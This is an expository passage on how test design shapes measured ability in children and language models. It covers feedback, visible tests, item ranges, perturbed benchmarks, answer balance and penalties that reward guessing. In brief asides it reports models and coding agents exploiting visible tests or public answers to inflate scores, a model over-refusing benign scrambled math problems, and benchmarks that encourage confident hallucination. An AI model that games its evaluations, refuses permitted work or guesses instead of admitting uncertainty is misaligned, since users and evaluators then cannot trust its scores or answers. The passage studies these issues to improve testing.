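How much the feedback reveals also matters. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) told small models only that their last answer was wrong and asked for another. Accuracy rose by just 2.45 percent on average. The gains were especially large on questions with two options, where ruling out one answer reveals the other. Someone who guesses among *m* options and never repeats a rejected one has a *k*/*m* chance of finding the right answer within *k* attempts. With three options, as on the balance scale, two guesses would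 succeed two thirds of the time.

More detailed feedback usually helps more. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for mistakes in another model's reasoning. On the 877 answers the panel flagged, accuracy rose from 57.6 to 71.2 percent when the feedback only pointed to particular steps, and to 76.2 percent with fuller comments. The extra five points can be credited to the fuller comments, but some of the first 13.6 may come from retrying, since the experiment did not test retrying without feedback.

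*FMC* (2025) did hold the number of attempts equal. It asked a model to translate mathematics problems into a formal language that software can check. Error messages from the checker made almost no difference. Four translations passed on the second attempt with the messages, and three passed without them. But feedback on whether the translation kept the problem's original meaning raised overall accuracy by about 10.5 percent.

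### Visible tests and interactive environments

In programming benchmarks, software tests decide whether a model's code is correct. If the model can see these tests beforehand, it can also infer from them what the tester expects. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five small models the same 148 programming tasks with no tests, about half the tests, or all of them. Phi-4 solved 23.6 percent of the tasks on its first try without tests, 42.6 percent with about half of them and 54.7 percent with all of them. The other four models showed the same pattern.

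The models may have written code to pass the particular tests they saw. That can't explain the whole gain, because a solution also had to pass the hidden tests. The researchers had also chosen short task descriptions, which can leave out details that the tests specify. Seeing the tests may therefore have helped the models work out what the tester wanted, while also giving away part of the solution.

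Telling the models not to use the tests hardly changed their scores. Phi-4 scored slightly higher, at 56.8 percent. A tester who wants to measure performance without this help has to remove the tests from the prompt.

Newer models can also benefit from visible tests, even when the tests cover earlier work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had coding agents handle a series of requests on the same software project. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 scored four to five points higher when they could see the tests for earlier requests, but not for the current one. The old tests helped the agents avoid breaking existing features and showed them names and conventions that the next request assumed. The study mainly compared projects built up by agents with projects built up by people, and the difference between them barely changed when the old tests were visible, so the study's conclusion stayed the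 same.

In an interactive environment, such as a game or a computer that an agent operates, every action produces a response. Using these responses is often part of the ability being tested, so removing them would change the task. The ARC puzzles in the experiment by Cupiał and colleagues come close to such an environment, but with the task held fixed. The puzzles normally require a single answer, but in this experiment software reported errors, such as a grid of the wrong size or cells that didn't match, and the teacher could use these reports in its feedback. On these puzzles and on Codeforces, where the teacher could see how the code had performed, models gained 5.5 to 6 points more from their own feedback than from retrying. They gained less on the other two benchmarks, where the teacher had no such reports. The reports probably helped by giving the models information they couldn't work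 out by rereading their own answers.

An evaluation should also give the system the same feedback it will get in use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who shows an agent the hidden test that rejected its code, although the finished product will only have public tests. The agent's second attempt measures what it can do with help its users can't provide.

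### Telling an ability revealed from an ability taught

A baseline without feedback shows how much of the result depends on the feedback. It should allow the same number of attempts, or the tester will count the benefit of retrying as a benefit of feedback. But the baseline doesn't show whether the feedback revealed an existing ability or taught a new one, since the score can rise in either case.

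Held-out items, which the test-taker never gets feedback on, show whether an improvement goes beyond the practised items. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly revised a program for analysing recordings of Quran recitation, guided by its score. In the first study, a higher score could mean either a better program or one that had memorised more of the answers. For the second, the researchers let the agents use 151 recordings, held back another 107, and did the final scoring themselves. They also removed the expected answers from the failure reports.

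*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) uses a similar check for agents that get a score after each of up to ten rounds, because an agent can raise that score by using the public answers as a shortcut. Held-out items are more useful if they differ from the practised ones in ways that matter. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) holds back reworded requests and borderline cases, such as an order whose value is exactly at the refund limit.

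Success on held-out items suggests that the test-taker has a general method, but it doesn't show when they acquired it. A child who learned Rule II five minutes ago can solve new distance problems as well as one who has used it for a year. A delayed test can show whether the new rule lasts, as it did for most of the children who moved from Rule I to Rule II.

For a language model, the closest equivalent is a fresh session, in which the model no longer has access to the earlier conversation. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) uses one to study whether models write different software tests after writing the code themselves. The model writes the tests either in the same conversation as the code or in a new session that contains only the task description, so comparing the two isolates the influence of the earlier conversation.

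But forgetting is less informative about a model than about a child. Ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. So the model should return to its baseline in a new session without feedback, whether the earlier feedback revealed an ability or taught one. The exceptions are agents that save notes for later sessions and models that developers retrain on the feedback.

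A more informative experiment would vary what the feedback or examples contain. If a model improves as much with scrambled answers as with correct ones, the examples are probably showing it which task to do. If the model can apply a code invented for the test, it must have learned the code from the prompt. The results are clearest if the tester starts with a block of items without feedback, because feedback may influence every later answer.

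## The range of items in the test

Even without feedback, the other items in a test can affect how someone answers each one. They make some features easier to notice, and people often judge an item by comparing it with the rest. The choice of items also limits what the tester can conclude, because two rules a person could be using may give different answers only on problems the test leaves out.

### The same cubes, alone and in pairs

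Whether an object sinks in water depends on its density, which is its mass divided by its volume. Children often seem to confuse density with heaviness, but older studies gave conflicting results. In a 1985 study, only a third of eight- and nine-year-olds could sort blocks by density when an aluminium block was heavier than a steel one. In a 1993 study, even preschoolers did better than chance at telling which objects would float. Kloos, Fisher and Van Orden (2010), in *Situated Naïve Physics*, suspected that the results differed because the studies presented their objects differently.

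The test used ten wooden cubes filled with lead and putty. Half had a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre and would sink, and the other half had a density of 0.5 and would float. The cubes came in seven masses, from 30 to 503 grams, and six volumes, from 39 to 405 cubic centimetres. Each mass or volume was about 60 percent larger than the one before, while the sinkers were four times as dense as the floaters. Density was therefore the only feature that split the cubes into two clear groups for someone handling them one after another.

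The researchers asked 58 children aged two to nine and 21 adults to pick up the cubes and predict whether they would sink or float. The researchers never put a cube in water or said whether an answer was right. In one part, people judged single cubes. In the other, they got two cubes at once and said whether both would sink, both would float, or one would sink and the other float. Every pair contained a sinker and a floater, but the sinker was either lighter than the floater or exactly as heavy, so comparing their weights was misleading or useless.

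Six cubes appeared in both parts. People judged 75 percent of them correctly when viewing them one at a time and 66 percent when viewing them in pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent. The difference was reliable for adults and for children aged six and over, but not for younger children.

To check whether judging two cubes at once is simply harder, Kloos and colleagues gave 25 four- and five-year-olds only pairs. The children judged 80 percent of the cubes correctly when the heavier cube was also the denser one, and 60 percent of the same cubes correctly when weight was no guide. So children of this age can judge pairs, but the 80 percent is little evidence that they understand density, because a child who thinks that heavy things sink would also get those pairs right. A big difference in weight was especially misleading. When the lighter cube was the one that sank, the children got 58 percent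 of the pairs right if the weights differed by 46 or 74 grams, but only 28 percent if they differed by 120 grams.

Everyone in the main experiment did the pairs first, so practice could have helped with the single cubes. For younger children, though, starting with pairs seems to have hurt performance on the single cubes. Ten children aged four and five who did only single cubes judged 77 percent of the six shared cubes correctly in their first block. They did better than children of the same age who had started with pairs, though the groups were small.

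The full set of cubes allowed a shortcut that the shared cubes did not. The two lightest cubes floated, the two heaviest sank, and at each of the three weights in between, one cube sank and one floated. A child who sorted by weight alone could get seven out of ten right. The four- and five-year-olds who were given only single cubes averaged 70 percent over all their trials, the same score as sorting by weight would give. But they got 69 percent on the six cubes in the middle, where sorting by weight would have given them 50. At least some of them must have used something other than weight, which a test without those six cubes could not have shown.

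Kloos and colleagues conclude that nobody can isolate a child's knowledge from the task. Their results also fit the weaker claim that children know something about density but are easily distracted by weight.

### Judging each item against the rest

*Prospect Relativity* (Stewart, Chater and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1954 experiment by the psychologist Wendell Garner. People heard tones and said whether each was more or less than half as loud as a reference tone of 90 decibels. One group heard tones between 55 and 65 decibels, another between 65 and 75, and a third between 75 and 85. Each group placed the half-loudness point at about the middle of its own range: 60 decibels in the first group, 70 in the second and 80 in the third.

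People who had heard quieter tones judged a 65-decibel tone to be more than half as loud as the reference tone, while people who had heard louder tones judged it to be less than half as loud, even though the reference tone was the same for everyone. A tester who ran only one group would have found a precise but arbitrary result. The experiment doesn't show whether the tones sounded different to the three groups. People may have been unsure what "half as loud" meant and used the middle of the range as the dividing line.

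The range of permitted answers can have a similar effect. Stewart and colleagues asked students how much a gamble, such as a 60 percent chance of winning £400, was worth to them. One group first named their own prices. Eight other students then chose from four prices that were all below the first group's average, and another eight chose from four that were all above it. If students had picked the price nearest to their own valuation, the option closest to the first group's average should have received more than half of the choices in at least one of these two groups. It got less than half in both, and the choices were spread over the four options in much the same way whether the prices were low or high.

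In a second version, each student saw low prices for some gambles and high prices for others. Students now favoured the prices closest to the free average, but still chose the closest one less than half the time. This suggests people can keep some of their own valuation when the options vary more.

### Large and small differences on the balance scale

Children's results on the balance scale also depend on the torque difference, which *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena* (Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt, 1994) defines as the gap between the torques of the two sides. The difference is 3 for 3@1 against 3@2, and 9 for 3@1 against 3@4. Both are distance items, and all of the standard rules treat them the same way, but Ferretti and Butterfield (1986) found that children do better when the torque difference is larger. Among children aged 6 to 11, the share who seemed to have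 mastered the torque rule ranged from 5 to 37 percent depending on the torque differences in the test, so a test made of items with extreme differences overstates children's ability.

Weaker rules can succeed on easy items. Shultz and colleagues calculated how often a child who adds weight and distance, instead of multiplying them, would be right on a balance scale with five pegs and up to five weights. Adding gives the right answer to 64 percent of the problems with a torque difference of 1, and to every problem with a difference of 5 or more. The largest possible difference is 24, so a tester could write a test that looks varied but on which adding and multiplying always give the same answer.

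But adding can't explain the whole effect. Shultz and colleagues point out that children's accuracy kept changing over a wide range of torque differences, including differences at which adding never fails. They also report the effect at every stage of development, even among children who seem to look only at weight.

Later evidence is mixed. Hofman and colleagues found a weaker effect on paper than in the online game, but even on paper, children who relied mostly on weight were more likely to get certain conflict items right when the torque difference was large.

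Filion and Sirois found no reliable benefit from a larger torque difference. Their 40 children got 59 percent of the problems right when one side had much more torque than the other, and 55 percent when both sides had small values. But the two sets weren't well matched, because only the set with small values included problems in which the scale balances. Accuracy was lowest, at 48 percent, when both sides had large weights and distances, although these problems had larger torque differences than the matching ones with small values. Perhaps children respond to how big the difference looks compared with what is on the scale.

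The effect is probably real, but its size seems to vary with the rest of the test. To find out which rule a child uses, a tester should include small and large differences within each item type.

### Altering familiar problems

A language model may have seen a public benchmark's problems in training, in which case its score doesn't show whether it solved them or recalled the answers. Testers therefore change the numbers, add irrelevant sentences, or replace a familiar convention with a new one.

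The early results looked bad for language models. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example from a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues. In the original problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The altered problem adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. The added detail doesn't affect the answer, but it made a language model of the time fail.

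The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2025. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into templates in which names and numbers could change. They made 50 variants of each template and tested 25 models. Accuracy was generally lower on the variants than on the original problems, which they saw as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Those models are now old, and the result is of historical interest.

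More recent models vary widely. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that kept the numbers and the answers. For example, they reversed the words, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, or mixed two problems together word by word. The prompt almost always explained how to recover the original text. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for five of the eight models.

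| Model | Average drop (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 |
| Nemotron-7B | 53 |

The similar figures for Claude and Nemotron have different causes. Claude refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. A refusal doesn't show whether a model can do the mathematics, so Claude's figure mostly measures how often it refused.

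One of the 13 alterations comes close to a counterfactual rule, in which the test-taker has to work with a convention that is false in ordinary life. The prompt replaced words in the problem with their opposites and included the new definitions, such as "most" meaning "least". All of the models handled this fairly well but had more trouble with changes to the layout. Gemini scored 99 percent on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65 percent when it ran up and down the columns.

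*A2RBench* (2026) applies the same kind of test to symbol puzzles. It measures how much a model's accuracy on abstract reasoning tasks drops when other symbols replace the original ones. The tasks are already hard, and GPT-5, the best of the GPT models, scored 38 percent on a set of 108. GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points on the original ARC puzzles when punctuation marks replaced the digits, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols could still lower the accuracy of a model from late 2025.

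Other items in the same prompt can also lower a model's score on an unchanged problem. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated problems in a row and graded only the last. Every open-weight model they tested got worse as the number of earlier problems grew, while the commercial models held up better. In a benchmark that puts many questions into one prompt, a question's position can therefore affect how difficult it appears.

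### Is it still the same problem?

One objection to these tests is that the altered problems may be harder than the originals, or defective. The example about Jessica and Claire shows how easily this can happen. If Jessica is 24 now, she was 4 twenty years ago, when Claire's father was 12. He is therefore 32 now, and since Claire is 18, he was 14 when she was born. The answer is still 24, but a careful reader might stop and wonder whether they had misread the problem.

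GSM-Symbolic had a less visible problem. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers in its variants tended to be larger than those in the original problems. They measured this for each problem by adding up the logarithms of its numbers:

γ = Σ log<sub>10</sub>(*n*)

A problem with the numbers 5, 12 and 300 has a γ of about 4.3. Changing the numbers to 9, 48 and 950 raises γ to about 5.6 and makes the arithmetic harder, but the reasoning stays the same.

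Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the original open-weight models. They used a statistical model that compares each problem with its own variants and allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change on the variants, and four of those changes were no longer significant when the researchers also took γ into account.

The researchers then let the eight models write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. For the small model phi-2, the drop disappeared, which suggests that it had trouble with calculation, not with working out what to calculate. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were hardly affected by large numbers, and their drop appeared only with the original prompt. The researchers could find no explanation for this except that the two models were repeating patterns from their training data.

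The re-evaluation weakens the original conclusion but doesn't refute it. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The researchers also left out the variants with irrelevant clauses and all of the commercial models. Arithmetic is an auxiliary demand only if the tester wants to measure reasoning alone.

Other controls screen out defective items before the test begins. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) admits a reworded problem only if it keeps the original numbers and answer and passes a validity check. It also separates misleading extra sentences from padding, so a tester can see whether a model was distracted or just had more to read. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes only names or the way numbers are written, such as "5 dollars" for "$5", and discards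 any pair in which the change makes the problem ambiguous.

*Seirênes* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to write the distracting sentences for its tests. Golikov and colleagues warn that a language model can introduce errors when it writes alterations, so they altered problems with fixed rules and used a program to check that the original text could be recovered exactly. They also applied the same clean-up to the unaltered problems, so that it couldn't cause any of the difference in scores between the two versions.

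Golikov and colleagues' scrambled problems add a task, since a model has to decode the text before solving the problem. They consider the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they tested no people. They also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the 32,000-token limit, so some models may have run out of tokens while decoding. Asking a model only to restore the original text would show whether the decoding or the solving went wrong. Testing people on the altered problems would also help. If people lose as much accuracy as the models do, the new version is probably just harder.

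A last control concerns how testers count the changes. *Fragile Reasoning* counts a flip whenever a model solves the original problem and fails the altered one. But some models also fail the original and solve the altered one. If *n*<sub>10</sub> is the number of flips, *n*<sub>01</sub> the number of changes in the other direction, and *n* the number of pairs, then

accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered items = (*n*<sub>10</sub> − *n*<sub>01</sub>)/*n*

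A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem, regardless of wording, will solve the original but fail the altered version in about a quarter of pairs, and do the reverse in another quarter. Counting only the first group would make the model look fragile, even though the alteration didn't affect its accuracy.

### Ceilings, floors and sudden progress

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to separate the best test-takers, and a floor effect occurs when it is too hard to separate the weakest. On a test with two possible answers, the floor is about 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. When Kloos and colleagues gave two- and three-year-olds such a test using only single cubes, the children scored 52 percent. Some of them may have had a vague idea of what floats, but the test was too hard for them to show it.

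Tests for language models are more often too easy than too hard. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) describes reasoning evaluation as saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right. Altered problems may separate models that score about the same on the originals.

Ceilings and floors also distort comparisons of how much an alteration lowers different models' scores. When Golikov and colleagues changed the direction of the text in the grid from rows to columns, Gemini fell from 99 to 65 percent and Qwen3-30B fell from 16 percent to almost 1. Gemini's larger drop doesn't show that it is more fragile, because Qwen could lose at most 16 points.

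The same drop in percentage points can also reflect different increases in mistakes. A model that falls from 95 to 85 percent makes three times as many mistakes, while one that falls from 55 to 45 percent makes about a fifth more. Długosz and colleagues avoid this problem by using odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The odds shrink by a factor of about 3.4 in the first case and about 1.5 in the second.

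The spread of difficulty also affects how progress looks over time. Suppose the smallest difference in distance that a child can notice on the balance scale shrinks from five pegs to one over several years. If every distance item in the test has a difference of two pegs, the child will fail all of them for years and then suddenly pass them all. If the test instead has equal numbers of items with differences of one, two, three and four pegs, the same child's score will climb from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. A jump is better evidence of a sudden discovery if it happens on easy and hard items at once.

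A simple formula shows the same thing for test-takers who are less consistent. Let *A* be someone's ability and *b* the difficulty of an item, and suppose that

*P*(correct) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*A* − *b*)</sup>)

If every item has a difficulty of 0, a rise in ability from −2 to 2 lifts the expected score from 12 to 88 percent. If the difficulties are spread evenly between −6 and 6, the same rise lifts it from 33 to 67 percent.

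A benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard will tend to show no progress at first, then a burst of progress, then a plateau. The plateau comes from the lack of harder problems and doesn't mean the models have stopped improving. A wider range of difficulty keeps a benchmark useful for longer but leaves fewer problems near any one level, so the benchmark compares models of similar ability less precisely.

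## Trial balance and the cost of a wrong answer

A test can include both easy and hard items and still have the same correct answer for most of them. Suppose test-takers must say whether each of 100 statements is true, and 80 are false. Someone who answers "no" every time without reading them scores 80 percent.

Balanced accuracy guards against this. It is the average of the percentage of true items answered correctly and the percentage of false items answered correctly. Always answering "no" scores 0 percent on the true items and 100 percent on the false ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. The selectivity measure that Li and colleagues used for the car-wash scenarios is balanced accuracy on a different scale, where a selectivity of *S* corresponds to a balanced accuracy of (1 + *S*)/2.

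### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, measures separately how well a test-taker can distinguish two kinds of item and how readily they say "yes". It assumes that every item gives the test-taker some evidence for "yes". True items give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so some false items look truer than some true ones. The test-taker says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion.

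In the simplest version, the evidence from true items and from false items forms two bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of true items that get a "yes", and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of false items that do. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

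Here *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The criterion *c* is 0 for someone who leans neither way and positive for someone who leans towards "no".

A lean towards one answer can be sensible. Let *C*<sub>F</sub> be what the test-taker loses by saying "yes" instead of "no" to a false item, and *C*<sub>M</sub> what they lose by saying "no" instead of "yes" to a true one. They will do best if they say "yes" only when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a true item as from a false one, where

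β = [*P*(false)/*P*(true)] × [*C*<sub>F</sub>/*C*<sub>M</sub>]

When the two bell curves have the same width, the best criterion is *c* = ln(β)/*d*′. In a test with 80 false and 20 true items where both errors are equally bad, β is 4, and the test-taker should strongly favour "no". If missing a true item is four times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1, and the test-taker should favour neither answer.

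The table shows how someone with a *d*′ of 1 would score, in percent, if they set the best criterion for each test and both kinds of error carried the same penalty.

| | 50 true, 50 false | 20 true, 80 false |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to true items | 69 | 19 |
| "Yes" to false items | 31 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 69 | 81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 69 | 58 |

The person is equally good at telling true from false on both tests, but on the lopsided test their accuracy is 12 points higher and their balanced accuracy is 11 points lower. Their accuracy on that test is only about one point higher than that of someone who always says "no". Balanced accuracy is low for a test-taker who ignores the items, but it also drops for one who adapts sensibly to the test. *d*′ avoids this problem if the bell curves are a fair description, but it can't be calculated directly from a hit rate of 0 or 100 percent.

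### How people adapt to the balance of a test

People learn how often each answer is right as they do a task, without being told. In *Sequential Effects in Response Time Reveal Learning Mechanisms and Event Representations*, Jones, Curran and colleagues (2013) studied people who pressed one of two keys as fast as they could. The response times suggest that people track how often each answer occurs and how often an answer repeats the previous one.

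The previous correct answer can affect choices even on a balanced test. Jones and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment by Engler in which people guessed, with no clues, which of two answers would be right next. Each answer was right half the time. People chose answer 1 on 60 percent of trials when it had just been right, but on only 40 percent when answer 2 had just been right.

Trial balance can also change how easily people seem to get distracted. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink that a word appears in. They take longer when the word "red" is in blue ink than when it is in red ink, a difference called the conflict effect. The effect is larger when the word matches the ink on most trials. Reading the word then usually helps, so people have a reason to pay attention to it, and they slow down more on the rare trials when it misleads them. Psychologists disagree about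 how much of this is a general shift in attention and how much comes from learning which colours go with which words. Either way, people would seem more distractible in a test with mostly matching trials than in one with mostly conflicting trials.

The apparent rule can also depend on how predictable the trials are. In two experiments, American undergraduates chose between two buttons on a touchscreen, only one of which earned points at first. Partway through each session of 24 choices, the buttons swapped roles without warning. The researchers asked the students not to count.

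In the first experiment, the swap always came after the twelfth choice. By the fifth session, 83 percent of the students were following a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, sticking with a button until it failed, then switching. By the tenth session, this had fallen to 44 percent, and a third of the students switched exactly at the swap, before the old button had failed, as they would if they were counting.

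In the second experiment, with 18 other students, the swap came at unpredictable points. Almost nobody showed the counting pattern, and about 84 percent followed win-stay, lose-shift from the sixth session on. Counting was the better method when it was possible, because a student who waits for a failure must make at least one mistake per session. A psychologist who had run only the second experiment would have seen almost no sign that students could use the counting method. The researchers didn't randomly assign students to the two experiments, but the unpredictable timing of the swap is by far the most likely reason for the difference.

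### The faux pas test

An imbalance in the correct answers once made a weak language model look better than people at understanding social blunders. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B on several tests of social reasoning. The results date from 2023, so they don't describe current models, but the follow-up experiments are still a good example of how to check a score.

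In one story from the faux pas test, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test-taker says whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, then answers the key question of whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer to the key question is "no" in every story.

GPT-4 did worse than people on this test, though it matched or beat them on every other test in the set. GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model overall, beat people here, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 runs.

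The GPT models answered that the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses. In nearly all their errors, they answered that the story didn't give enough information. Strachan and colleagues therefore reworded the question to ask whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every story right, and GPT-3.5 improved greatly. In signal detection terms, GPT-4 could infer what Lisa probably believed but had applied a very strict criterion for stating it.

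Even with the new wording, the correct answer was the same every time, so a model that always assumed the speaker didn't know would get full marks with either wording. The researchers therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories. In one the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, in another it suggested that the speaker did, and in a neutral version it suggested neither. They also gave the models each item in a separate chat, because in the original test a model saw all the stories in one chat and could have picked up a pattern.

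GPT-4's answers changed with the story, much as those of 900 new human participants did. In 42 of 90 neutral trials, it answered that it couldn't tell, compared with 6 of 90 when the remark was a faux pas. LLaMA2-70B showed no reliable difference between the neutral stories and those in which the speaker seemed to know. Strachan and colleagues conclude that the model's earlier success may have been illusory. That seems mostly right, but LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" more often for a faux pas than for a neutral remark, so the stories had some effect on its answers.

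The other question, whether anybody had said something they shouldn't have, revealed a bias towards "yes". The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers.

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Speaker seems to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71 | 88 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the faux pas stories alone, all three models score perfectly and people score lowest. If we count "no" as the right answer to the neutral stories, balanced accuracy is 92 percent for GPT-4, 82 percent for people, 64 percent for GPT-3.5 and 50 percent for LLaMA2-70B.

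It is debatable whether GPT-4's original answers were wrong. The story doesn't specify what Lisa knew, and to be scored correct, a test-taker must commit to the most likely explanation, as people usually do. Whether that is better than saying "I can't tell" depends on the consequences of a mistake.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *k* points, and "don't know" earns nothing. Someone who is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* points from answering. This is more than zero only if

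*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, answering raises the test-taker's expected score if they are more than 50 percent sure. The threshold rises to 75 percent with a penalty of 3 points and to 90 percent with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep hallucinating, or producing plausible falsehoods, partly because tests reward guessing. They asked an open model for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on any test that only counts right answers.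 Developers use such tests to tune and select their models. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could rate it below an answer containing factual errors.

One proposed remedy is to add a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and state it in the prompt, as some human exams do. India's JEE entrance exam has penalised wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

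*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers first asked the questions with no scoring rule, then asked them again with an instruction never to abstain. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
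|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told always to answer | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told always to answer | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

When no rule was stated, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.09 points per wrong answer would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models had to answer, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. The original accuracy gap therefore reflected how willing each model was to guess, and a tester who took it as a difference in knowledge would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

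GPT-5-mini had also been fairly good at choosing when not to answer. It was right on about 43 percent of the questions it chose to answer, but on only about 9 percent of the additional ones it answered when instructed to.

The researchers then tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the prompt did not state a scoring rule, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models, and Gemini's fell from 71 to 61 percent. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the method. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the same method improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

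Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped by itself. When the penalty was 1 point, stating it raised Grok 4's average score per question from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But none of the models became cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

These experiments show that accuracy scores give developers a reason to prefer models that guess. The researchers didn't train models under different scoring rules, so it's unclear from this work how much of today's hallucination comes from that incentive.

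### Benchmarks that give credit for abstaining

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an automated system to generate 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, such as the heating value of a type of coal to one decimal place. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. If *c* is the number of right answers, *i* the number of wrong ones and *n* the number of questions, the score is

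100 × (*c* − *i*)/*n*

Only three of 36 models scored above zero in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered slightly more questions correctly (39 percent, against Claude's 36).

Models have improved much since then. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 percent of the questions right and has the highest net score, 67. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent. Fable's two scores imply that it answers about 12 percent of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 percent it doesn't get right, so it still often guesses when it could decline to answer.

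A low hallucination rate is weak evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8 percent, and a model with almost no knowledge could reach zero by declining every question.

AbstentionBench tests a different kind of restraint, which is whether a model declines questions that nobody could answer as written, for example because a premise is missing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes the benchmark's 20 datasets, which range from school mathematics to moral dilemmas and cover six reasons a question may be unanswerable. Every dataset also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always declining. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports AbstentionBench results suggesting that training a model to reason makes it worse at declining unanswerable questions, even though it can also make the model better at solving problems.

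### Objections to penalties

One objection is that a penalty for wrong answers makes the score depend on boldness. Suppose two students each know 60 of 100 answers for certain and are 70 percent sure of the rest. With a penalty of 1 point, a student who answers everything can expect 60 + 28 − 12 = 76 points, while one who answers only when certain will get 60. The 16-point difference comes from their willingness to answer when unsure, not from how much they know. A tester who only wants to measure knowledge can avoid this by dropping the penalty and requiring an answer to every question. If the aim is to predict how a system will do in a job where mistakes have serious consequences, the tester needs to measure boldness too.

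Models may also react to the wording of the rule rather than to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91 percent. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

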